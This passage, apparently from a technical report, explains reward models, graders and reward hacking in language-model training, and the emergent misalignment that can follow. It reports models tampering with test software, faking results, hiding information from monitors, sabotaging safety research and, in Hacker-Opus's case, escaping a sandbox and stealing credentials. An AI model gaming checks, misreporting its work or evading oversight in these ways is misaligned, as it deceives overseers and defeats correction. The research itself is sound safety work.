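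| Rubric applied by a model | A list of criteria for each task and a model's time for each answer | Open-ended work, item by item | The model accepts near misses, and the list omits faults |
| Users' reactions | A product in regular use, and work to interpret what people say | Whether the result helped that person | Satisfied users say little, and some users reward flattery |
| Approval of each step | A judgement at every step | Whether a step looks sensible in advance | Bad steps can look good, and good ones can look pointless |

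### From comparisons to a score

People often struggle to mark answers on a consistent scale, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model converts these choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here r is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and produces a score. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The loss for one comparison is

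−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Score gap, r(a) − r(b) | Predicted chance that a person prefers a | Loss if they choose a | Loss if they choose b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. When the gap is 1, the push is 0.27 if the person chooses a and 0.73 in the opposite direction if they choose b. If a fraction p of raters prefers a, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals p, so the gap settles at

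ln(p / (1 − p)).

The comparisons determine only the gaps. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

### How raters' habits become points

The same formula converts raters' habits into points. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time when it has one extra paragraph. Each extra paragraph is then worth ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. If errors are hard to spot, raters might choose a correct answer over an incorrect one of the same length only 70 percent of the time, which makes being correct worth 0.85 points. If the reward model adds these points up, an incorrect answer with three extra paragraphs earns 1.22 points for length and scores higher than a short correct one. The raters never made that comparison, and they might well have chosen the correct answer.

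Likewise, if raters tend to prefer replies that match their opinions, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training produces a sycophantic model. Thumbs-up ratings carry a similar risk, as the GPT-4o update that flattered its users showed.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts using rewards learned from human comparisons. The summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but reinforcement learning doubled the length of the models' summaries.

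Some faults in reward models don't correspond to any visible habit of the raters. In the same study, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in a set of assistant conversations used a list format. After training, about half of the model's replies used one. Checking the human data for biased choices would not have revealed this, because the problem appeared only when the reward model scored answers unlike those in the data.

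### The goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also unintentionally favour a habit, which can then spread to other models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

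Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that many were in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with it as without it. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

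OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI also reused some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen responses. Rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins could therefore teach later models to write about goblins, and those models could produce more such examples. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5,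 along with others mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblin mentions.

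The comparisons on matched tasks are good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. It is less clear how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the reward. The habit had not shown up in any evaluation score or training metric. People noticed it because goblins are funny and easy to search for, and a subtler habit could spread in the same way for longer before anyone noticed.

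### Averaging several reward models

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores, which helps if the models make different mistakes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules: take the average, take the lowest score, or take the average minus a multiple of the variance. When the models disagree, the last two give a score below the average. The models' scores also need a common zero point, because training on comparisons determines only the gaps between each model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues set one by adding a small penalty to the loss.

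Researchers pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text each network saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times. The resulting 25 reward models per size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

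A best-of-n test on Reddit summaries measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model. A single reward model averaged a win rate of 85.3 percent. Combining five that shared their pretraining raised it to 87.3 percent, and combining five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90 percent. A larger reward model, trained on the same human data, judged the comparisons. In reinforcement learning, combining separately pretrained models also made overoptimisation rarer, but separate pretraining is expensive.

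The combined models still failed when all the members made the same mistake. The growth in lists and the doubling of summary length both occurred with five separately pretrained reward models. When the researchers instead rewarded factual accuracy, every member favoured short summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contain an error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why extra members help so little with shared mistakes. If J graders have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average score has variance

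σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Their average disagreement, measured as the variance among their scores, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, provided they have no other systematic differences. For five graders with σ = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | Equivalent number of independent graders | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

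If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 graders reduces error slightly less than averaging two independent ones. Graders also disagree least when their average is least reliable, so penalizing disagreement does little against shared errors.

Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the graders' scores alone. If every grader overrates long answers by one point, their scores are identical to those accurate graders would give if long answers really were one point better. Developers need outside evidence to distinguish the two cases. A single stronger grader isn't enough, because random noise in its scores looks just like an error shared by all the others. Developers can tell the noise from the shared error with two outside checks whose errors are independent, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

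Members of an ensemble often share errors, partly because developers often fine-tune them from one base model, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out. But using different models does not guarantee success. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model using the judgements of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

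Singha (2026) describes a method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that gives a reward less weight when the agent's value estimates disagree with one another or when human annotators do. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small grid worlds, but the annotators in those tests were simulated. It also assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. That assumption failed for the lists and long summaries, because the reward models confidently agreed on them.

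### What a test suite can't check

A verifiable reward avoids many of these problems. An answer key for a mathematics problem gives no credit for politeness or length. But a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets full marks, and one that writes the right answer in an unexpected format may get none.

Software tests have similar gaps. The Qwen Team builds coding tasks from real repairs to open-source projects. For each task, it restores the project to its state before the repair and requires the tests to fail on that version and pass on the repaired one. This confirms that the tests distinguish the two versions, but not that they match the instructions. Some instructions had only a few words or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked an unrelated function or required the program to reproduce a typo from the original repair.

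The team built a model-based judge to find such tasks by reading the files and running commands. Bad tasks were much more common among those an earlier model had never solved, so a task with no successes may be broken and not just hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third benchmark.

Even a sound test sees only the final code and not how the model obtained it. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often a model used various shortcuts in training, and how often those attempts passed:

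| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Attempts that retrieved the solution passed more often than average, so training would tend to reinforce retrieval. Attempts that involved tampering passed less often, perhaps because the team had already closed some loopholes, or because models tamper mostly when they are stuck.

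The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, file edits and network use, and penalised suspicious steps. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
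| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Clean passes rose by 20 points, a large improvement, even though the total pass rate fell by nearly 8. But the same kind of monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement, so any pass that used a shortcut it missed counts as clean. The cheating also casts doubt on the paper's description of unit tests as relatively robust.

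The problem also affects released models. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out, Rogero reports.

### Hardening the environment

Developers can also remove shortcuts before a model finds them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs, processing data and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but the environment had weaknesses typical of public benchmarks, such as grading scripts and extra data that the model could read. Thaman measured cheating separately from success, so an attempt could count as both.

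In one task, a model had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them, using only two calls. Another task required submitting a trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never opened the model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6 percent. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning increased cheating, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

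Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the grading software, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, a relative drop of 87.7 percent. The success rate barely changed, falling from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so most models could do the work without the shortcuts. The most effective measure was protecting the grading software and its boundaries, which alone reduced exploits by 41.5 percent.

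Low rates of shortcut-taking on easy tasks did not always stay low on harder ones. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate rose for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 percent and R1-Zero from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but the rise across all the models is strong evidence that difficulty affects the rate. The models studied are now well behind the best available, and a newer model might find ways around the same defences.

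### Rubrics graded by a model

A rubric is a way to grade answers that tests can't check, such as medical explanations and research summaries. It lists criteria with weights, and a model judges whether the answer meets each one. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points but misses one worth 2 scores 0.8.

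Rubrics are easier to inspect than a reward model's single number, but models can exploit them too. In 2025, Yun He and colleagues saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader, and proposed extra criteria to discourage this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric.

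To study the grader's mistakes, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then judged the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three judges rejected.

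| Grader and subject | Share of new credit that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both graders made the same three kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third of the cases. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug's risk without explaining it. They also gave credit for claims that the answer implied but never stated, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

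A better grader cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

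The rubrics' content probably explains this. About 90 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights. The judges that compared answers without a rubric were also models and may have had their own biases.

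Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases to see how quickly a model would find them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric-based score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praise for itself, and tracked the score without the bonus separately. Hacking emerged in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers early in training:

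| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds of the feature in good answers relative to poor ones | Training step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Praise for itself | 0.53 | 478 |

Training reinforces a feature that often appears in good answers along with the answers themselves, so the model produces it and receives the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, but the damage was clear. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

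One defence, tested in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random set of rubric criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on the same weaknesses. According to a stronger judge, this improved results by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training. The two approaches address different problems, because dropping criteria cannot supply a missing one.

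### Graders that try out the work

Some faults appear only when someone uses the result. The Qwen Team first graded web pages by giving a model the source code, screenshots and a rubric averaging about 26 items. This grader ranked eight models much as people did, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of head-to-head comparisons. A grader can therefore look reliable when ranking models but still give poor feedback on single answers, which is the feedback that training uses.

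Models trained with graders of this kind learned to write increasingly long code to raise their scores. The team therefore built a grader that planned clicks and other actions, carried them out in a real browser and judged recordings of the results. Training with this grader produced better pages without the growth in length, because extra code earned nothing unless it changed how the page behaved. To save money and limit errors, the team had the grader plan all its actions in advance, so it could not adjust them to how the page responded.

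To grade whole software projects, the team used an agent that wrote and ran its own tests. Early versions often judged the code only by reading it. Others fixed the project's bugs before grading it, or explained away failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects 67.4 percent of the time, up from 57.9 percent, but adding more rules lowered this to 59.6 percent.

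*The Verification Horizon* calls users "the most faithful verifiers" because they know what they wanted. The team collected conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and used a model to label the engineers' reactions. Excluding the initial requests, 3.5 percent of the engineers' messages were positive and 20 percent were negative. Satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next request without comment.

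The model scored 28.1 percent on an internal benchmark when trained towards responses the engineers liked and away from those they disliked, compared with 14.8 percent when trained to imitate all the responses equally. In another test, discarding the disliked responses made results worse, probably because they still contained useful work. The engineers could run the code to see whether it worked, but a person asking for personal advice has no such check, so their approval is weaker evidence that the advice was good.

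The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving their graders too. Its experiments support repairing graders regularly, but they cover a limited range of models and tasks and cannot show that every fixed reward will eventually fail.

### Grading each step

Most of these graders score a finished result. In a 50-step task, a single score at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Grading each step gives more feedback and can catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, but it requires many more judgements. Step-by-step grading also does not prevent a model from using one step to make a later reward easier to get, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it.

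Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected later rewards,

while a MONA agent learns to choose the one with the highest

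immediate reward + overseer's approval.

In one of their experiments, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward if the tests were correct, even if they were too simple to be useful. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. Some invented numbers show how MONA changes the incentive:

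| Tests written in the first step | Reward for correct tests | Later reward for code | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second reward easier to earn. With MONA, training favours thorough tests as long as the overseer finds them more useful, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick. In the experiment, the MONA model earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did much better on separate high-quality tests.

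The researchers also tested a model that reviewed loan applications while a monitor watched its notes for mentions of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in coded notes and use it in the final decision. In a small grid world, an agent trained the ordinary way learned to block a camera to score twice. Agents trained with MONA did neither. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no training incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has one to influence the approval for its current step.

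The overseer must judge a step without seeing its results, because approval that depends on results brings back the incentive to manipulate later rewards. This rules out some easy automatic ways of grading steps. Noisy approval can still work fairly well, but an overseer with better foresight produces a better policy.

MONA cannot prevent a model from exploiting the reward in a single step, such as by flattering a user. It also keeps the model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo baffled experts with a move that later proved brilliant, and that an overseer would probably not have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They intended it for future systems whose plans people cannot reliably evaluate.

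## What models learn when gaming the metric pays

Training reinforces any cheating that a grader misses. The model may learn only that trick. It may also learn to cheat on tasks it has never seen, or begin to deceive and sabotage where no score is at stake. Experiments since 2025 have produced each of these outcomes, and researchers are still unsure what determines which one occurs.

### From fooling tests to sabotage

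The concern began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to imitate insecure code. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

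Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the accidental case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their experiment. MacDiarmid's team first made sure the model knew some ways to fool a test suite, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They either described the tricks in the prompt or trained the model on invented documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks where the tricks worked, in environments from Anthropic's real training runs. Finally, they gave the model six tests of its behaviour that were unrelated to those tasks.

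The models that had learned to cheat pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. One wrote a weakened tool for detecting misaligned models, probably to avoid being caught by it, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The coding tasks had not rewarded any of this behavior. Reading documents about cheating was not enough to cause it, because the documents did not raise the model's misalignment score before reinforcement learning.

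A smaller experiment on a public model shows the timing more clearly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at the loopholes. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a system for monitoring it from being introduced, and whether it would try to gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

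The misalignment score rose as the model began to cheat, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the tasks without loopholes, and these models ended up less misaligned than the cheaters. The extra misalignment therefore came with the cheating and was not a general effect of reinforcement learning on code.

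### An Opus model trained to cheat

Anthropic later ran a larger version of the experiment, described in its post *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026). According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (2026), the company trained an Opus-class model on many production environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking. Anthropic named the model Hacker-Opus and regards it as a plausible stand-in for what its normal training might produce without so much effort to prevent and detect reward hacking.

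In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. This is still cheating for a score, but on a far larger scale than editing a test file. It resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

Other misbehaviour had no obvious connection to a score. When a researcher asked, Hacker-Opus gave advice on building biological weapons and on using a "dirty bomb" to kill as many civilians as possible. Learning to cheat may have damaged the model's conduct in general, or the run may have lacked some of the training that teaches released models to refuse such requests. Comparing Hacker-Opus with a model trained in the same way on repaired environments would help distinguish between these explanations.

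### Models that learned to cheat but changed little else

Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the 2025 experiment on open models. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose full training process is public, and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models learned to cheat in most of the set-ups, but the wider misbehaviour was patchy. These are the results for the Olmo models that had learned the tricks from documents:

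| Model and run | General questions | Questions about its aims | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| 7 billion, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| 32 billion, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 32 billion, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Judging from the averages, the two remaining tests came out at about zero. Most of the effect in the smaller model comes from one scenario, so calling the misalignment "broad" is generous. The smaller model's increase is also less certain than the table suggests, because a copy trained without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the larger gpt-oss model learned to cheat, but its misalignment score went down.

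Scoring may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's results. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges sometimes counted small models' gibberish or confusion as misalignment. They switched to a stricter judge that counted only clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less spread. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger gpt-oss model on a varied set of coding environments without telling them about any loopholes, and both models found some. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" before trying one. In an environment designed to resist simple tricks, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

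The habit carried over to some new environments. In one, which involved speeding up a calculation, gpt-oss found loopholes that Yudelson and Ivanov hadn't expected. Like the later o3 checkpoints, both models also sought reward more than they had before training. But in less familiar settings they often tried one exploit and gave up, even where a little exploration would have revealed an easy way to a high score. Both models scored about zero on the six tests from the 2025 study, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed, as it had before training.

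Yudelson and Ivanov think their models probably learned a set of separate tricks rather than a new character or a strong drive for reward. They suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. A model that discovers many different tricks for itself may never connect them in this way. Both models could still develop emergent misalignment, because imitation training on bad examples produced it. However, almost all the training environments involved software, and a longer or better-tuned run might have had a wider effect.

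The Llama result complicates this explanation, because in Jose and Stastny's basic experiment the model learned about the loopholes only from its prompt, yet the misalignment still spread. The choice of model probably matters too. Publication bias may also play a part. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking.

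### Models that were slow to cheat at all

Some models barely learn to cheat in training, so there is little cheating that could spread to other behavior. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes, the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and the secure grader's scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

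EleutherAI then trained larger models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of cheating and tested them on the other 13 kinds:

| Model | Cheated when asked to look for loopholes | Cheated when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | About 35% | Under 5% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | About 35% | About 25% |

The two models were about equally able to find the new loopholes, but only gpt-oss regularly used them without being asked. A developer who tested only whether a model *could* cheat would have missed this difference. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned slowly because it was less inclined to cheat, which would fit the earlier two-action example. The experiment provides little evidence about whether Qwen would misbehave more widely once it had learned to cheat.

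Cheating can also spread between agents and carry over to new tasks without any change to a model's parameters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on teams of agents that shared a record of their work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose earlier record had also been empty. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled as rejected copied it anyway.

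### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

If a model picks up a bad character along with a trick, developers might try to separate the two through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. They might write in the prompt that the only aim is to pass the tests and that reward hacking is acceptable here. They remove this statement after training.

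The proposed explanation is that models already associate breaking instructions to cheat on a test with being an assistant that ignores what people want. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded answer. This may include the disregard for instructions, which the model then shows in other situations. If the prompt permits the shortcut, a well-behaved assistant could take it too, so rewarding it should change the model's character less.

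In the 2025 Anthropic study, inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy tested. The models still cheated, but the misbehaviour did not spread. Jose and Stastny found the same with Llama. Their inoculated models cheated but had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has also used the method in production training.

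Inoculation can prevent cheating when a model learns by imitation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises an October 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model on demonstrations of test hacking, with prompts that asked for the hacks. The model learned to cheat only on request, so it didn't hack tests when the request was absent. In reinforcement learning on environments where cheating earns reward, inoculation limits the spread of misbehaviour, but the cheating continues, and permission can make the model learn to cheat sooner.

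The evidence for the explanation is mixed. If permission helps, a strict ban that the model learns to break should make things worse. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by telling their model that reward hacking was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned system. Cheating dipped and then rebounded, and the ban made almost no difference to the results on tests of wider misbehaviour. But they introduced the ban after the model had learned to cheat, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned it. The model may have stopped paying attention to that part of its prompt, in which case breaking the ban may have taught it little.

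Golechha and colleagues also got unclear results. They trained the smaller Olmo model with six different prompts, and the runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of monitor disruption and framing. They did only one training run per prompt, so chance could explain the ordering.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

An inoculated model can look well behaved until its input resembles its training context. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It also affects two simpler remedies, which are mixing bad training examples with good ones and training on good examples afterwards.

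In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90 percent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in the standard test, but 25 percent of the time when the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code.

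With inoculation prompting, the prompt can become a cue for the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt set it off, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how developers would use the method in reinforcement learning. These experiments all used imitation, so they don't measure how large the effect would be in a full reinforcement learning run.

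The 2025 Anthropic study found a similar pattern after ordinary training on human feedback. The Decoder reports that the model seemed well behaved in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. A developer who checks a coding model by chatting with it could miss the misalignment. More varied safety training worked better, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the study.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, so that no special prompt would be needed later. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept the idea. It defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning it was *more* misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents:

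| Preparation before learning to cheat | Misalignment score across runs |
|---|---|
| No documents | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents approving of reward hacking | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The scores from the five runs without the documents do not overlap with those from the four runs with them. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents by chance only once in 126 times. The documents alone made the model do worse on the monitoring test, so some of the misalignment was there before it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. In a separate experiment, documents did link reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to what it will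 learn from cheating.

### Removing the payoff or punishing the cheat

Fixing the environment addresses the problem earlier than inoculation does, because if a loophole doesn't work, training has no cheating to reinforce and none can spread to other behavior. Hardening the environment worked well in Thaman's benchmark, but developers can close only the loopholes they know about. Inoculation also covers unknown loopholes if the permission to cheat is broad enough, but the model still cheats.

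Penalties leave the loophole open and make it less attractive. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. Let M be the reward for the task and P the penalty. The agent completes the task with probability h if it keeps the rule and v if it breaks it, and the monitor detects a violation with probability d. If the agent keeps its task reward even when the monitor catches it, breaking the rule earns more on average when

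vM − dP > hM, or equivalently dP < (v − h)M.

Suppose that M is 1, P is 2, h is 0.4 and v is 0.9:

| Chance of detection | Average reward for breaking the rule | Average reward for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, the penalty works if the monitor catches more than a quarter of violations, but that threshold can shift during training. Penalising only what a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal its cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) also examines this danger. Baum therefore argues that further training can make an agent less safe, and that improving the monitor helps but does not remove the incentive.

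A much larger penalty can also discourage honest work. Raising P to 10 would lower the required detection rate to 5 percent. But if the monitor also wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest attempts, the average reward for honest work would fall by 0.5 to 0.4, and the agent would do better to attempt nothing. Repairing the environment instead removes the gain from breaking the rule. Once breaking the rule no longer helps complete the task, v equals h, and even a small chance of a small penalty is enough to make honest work the better choice.

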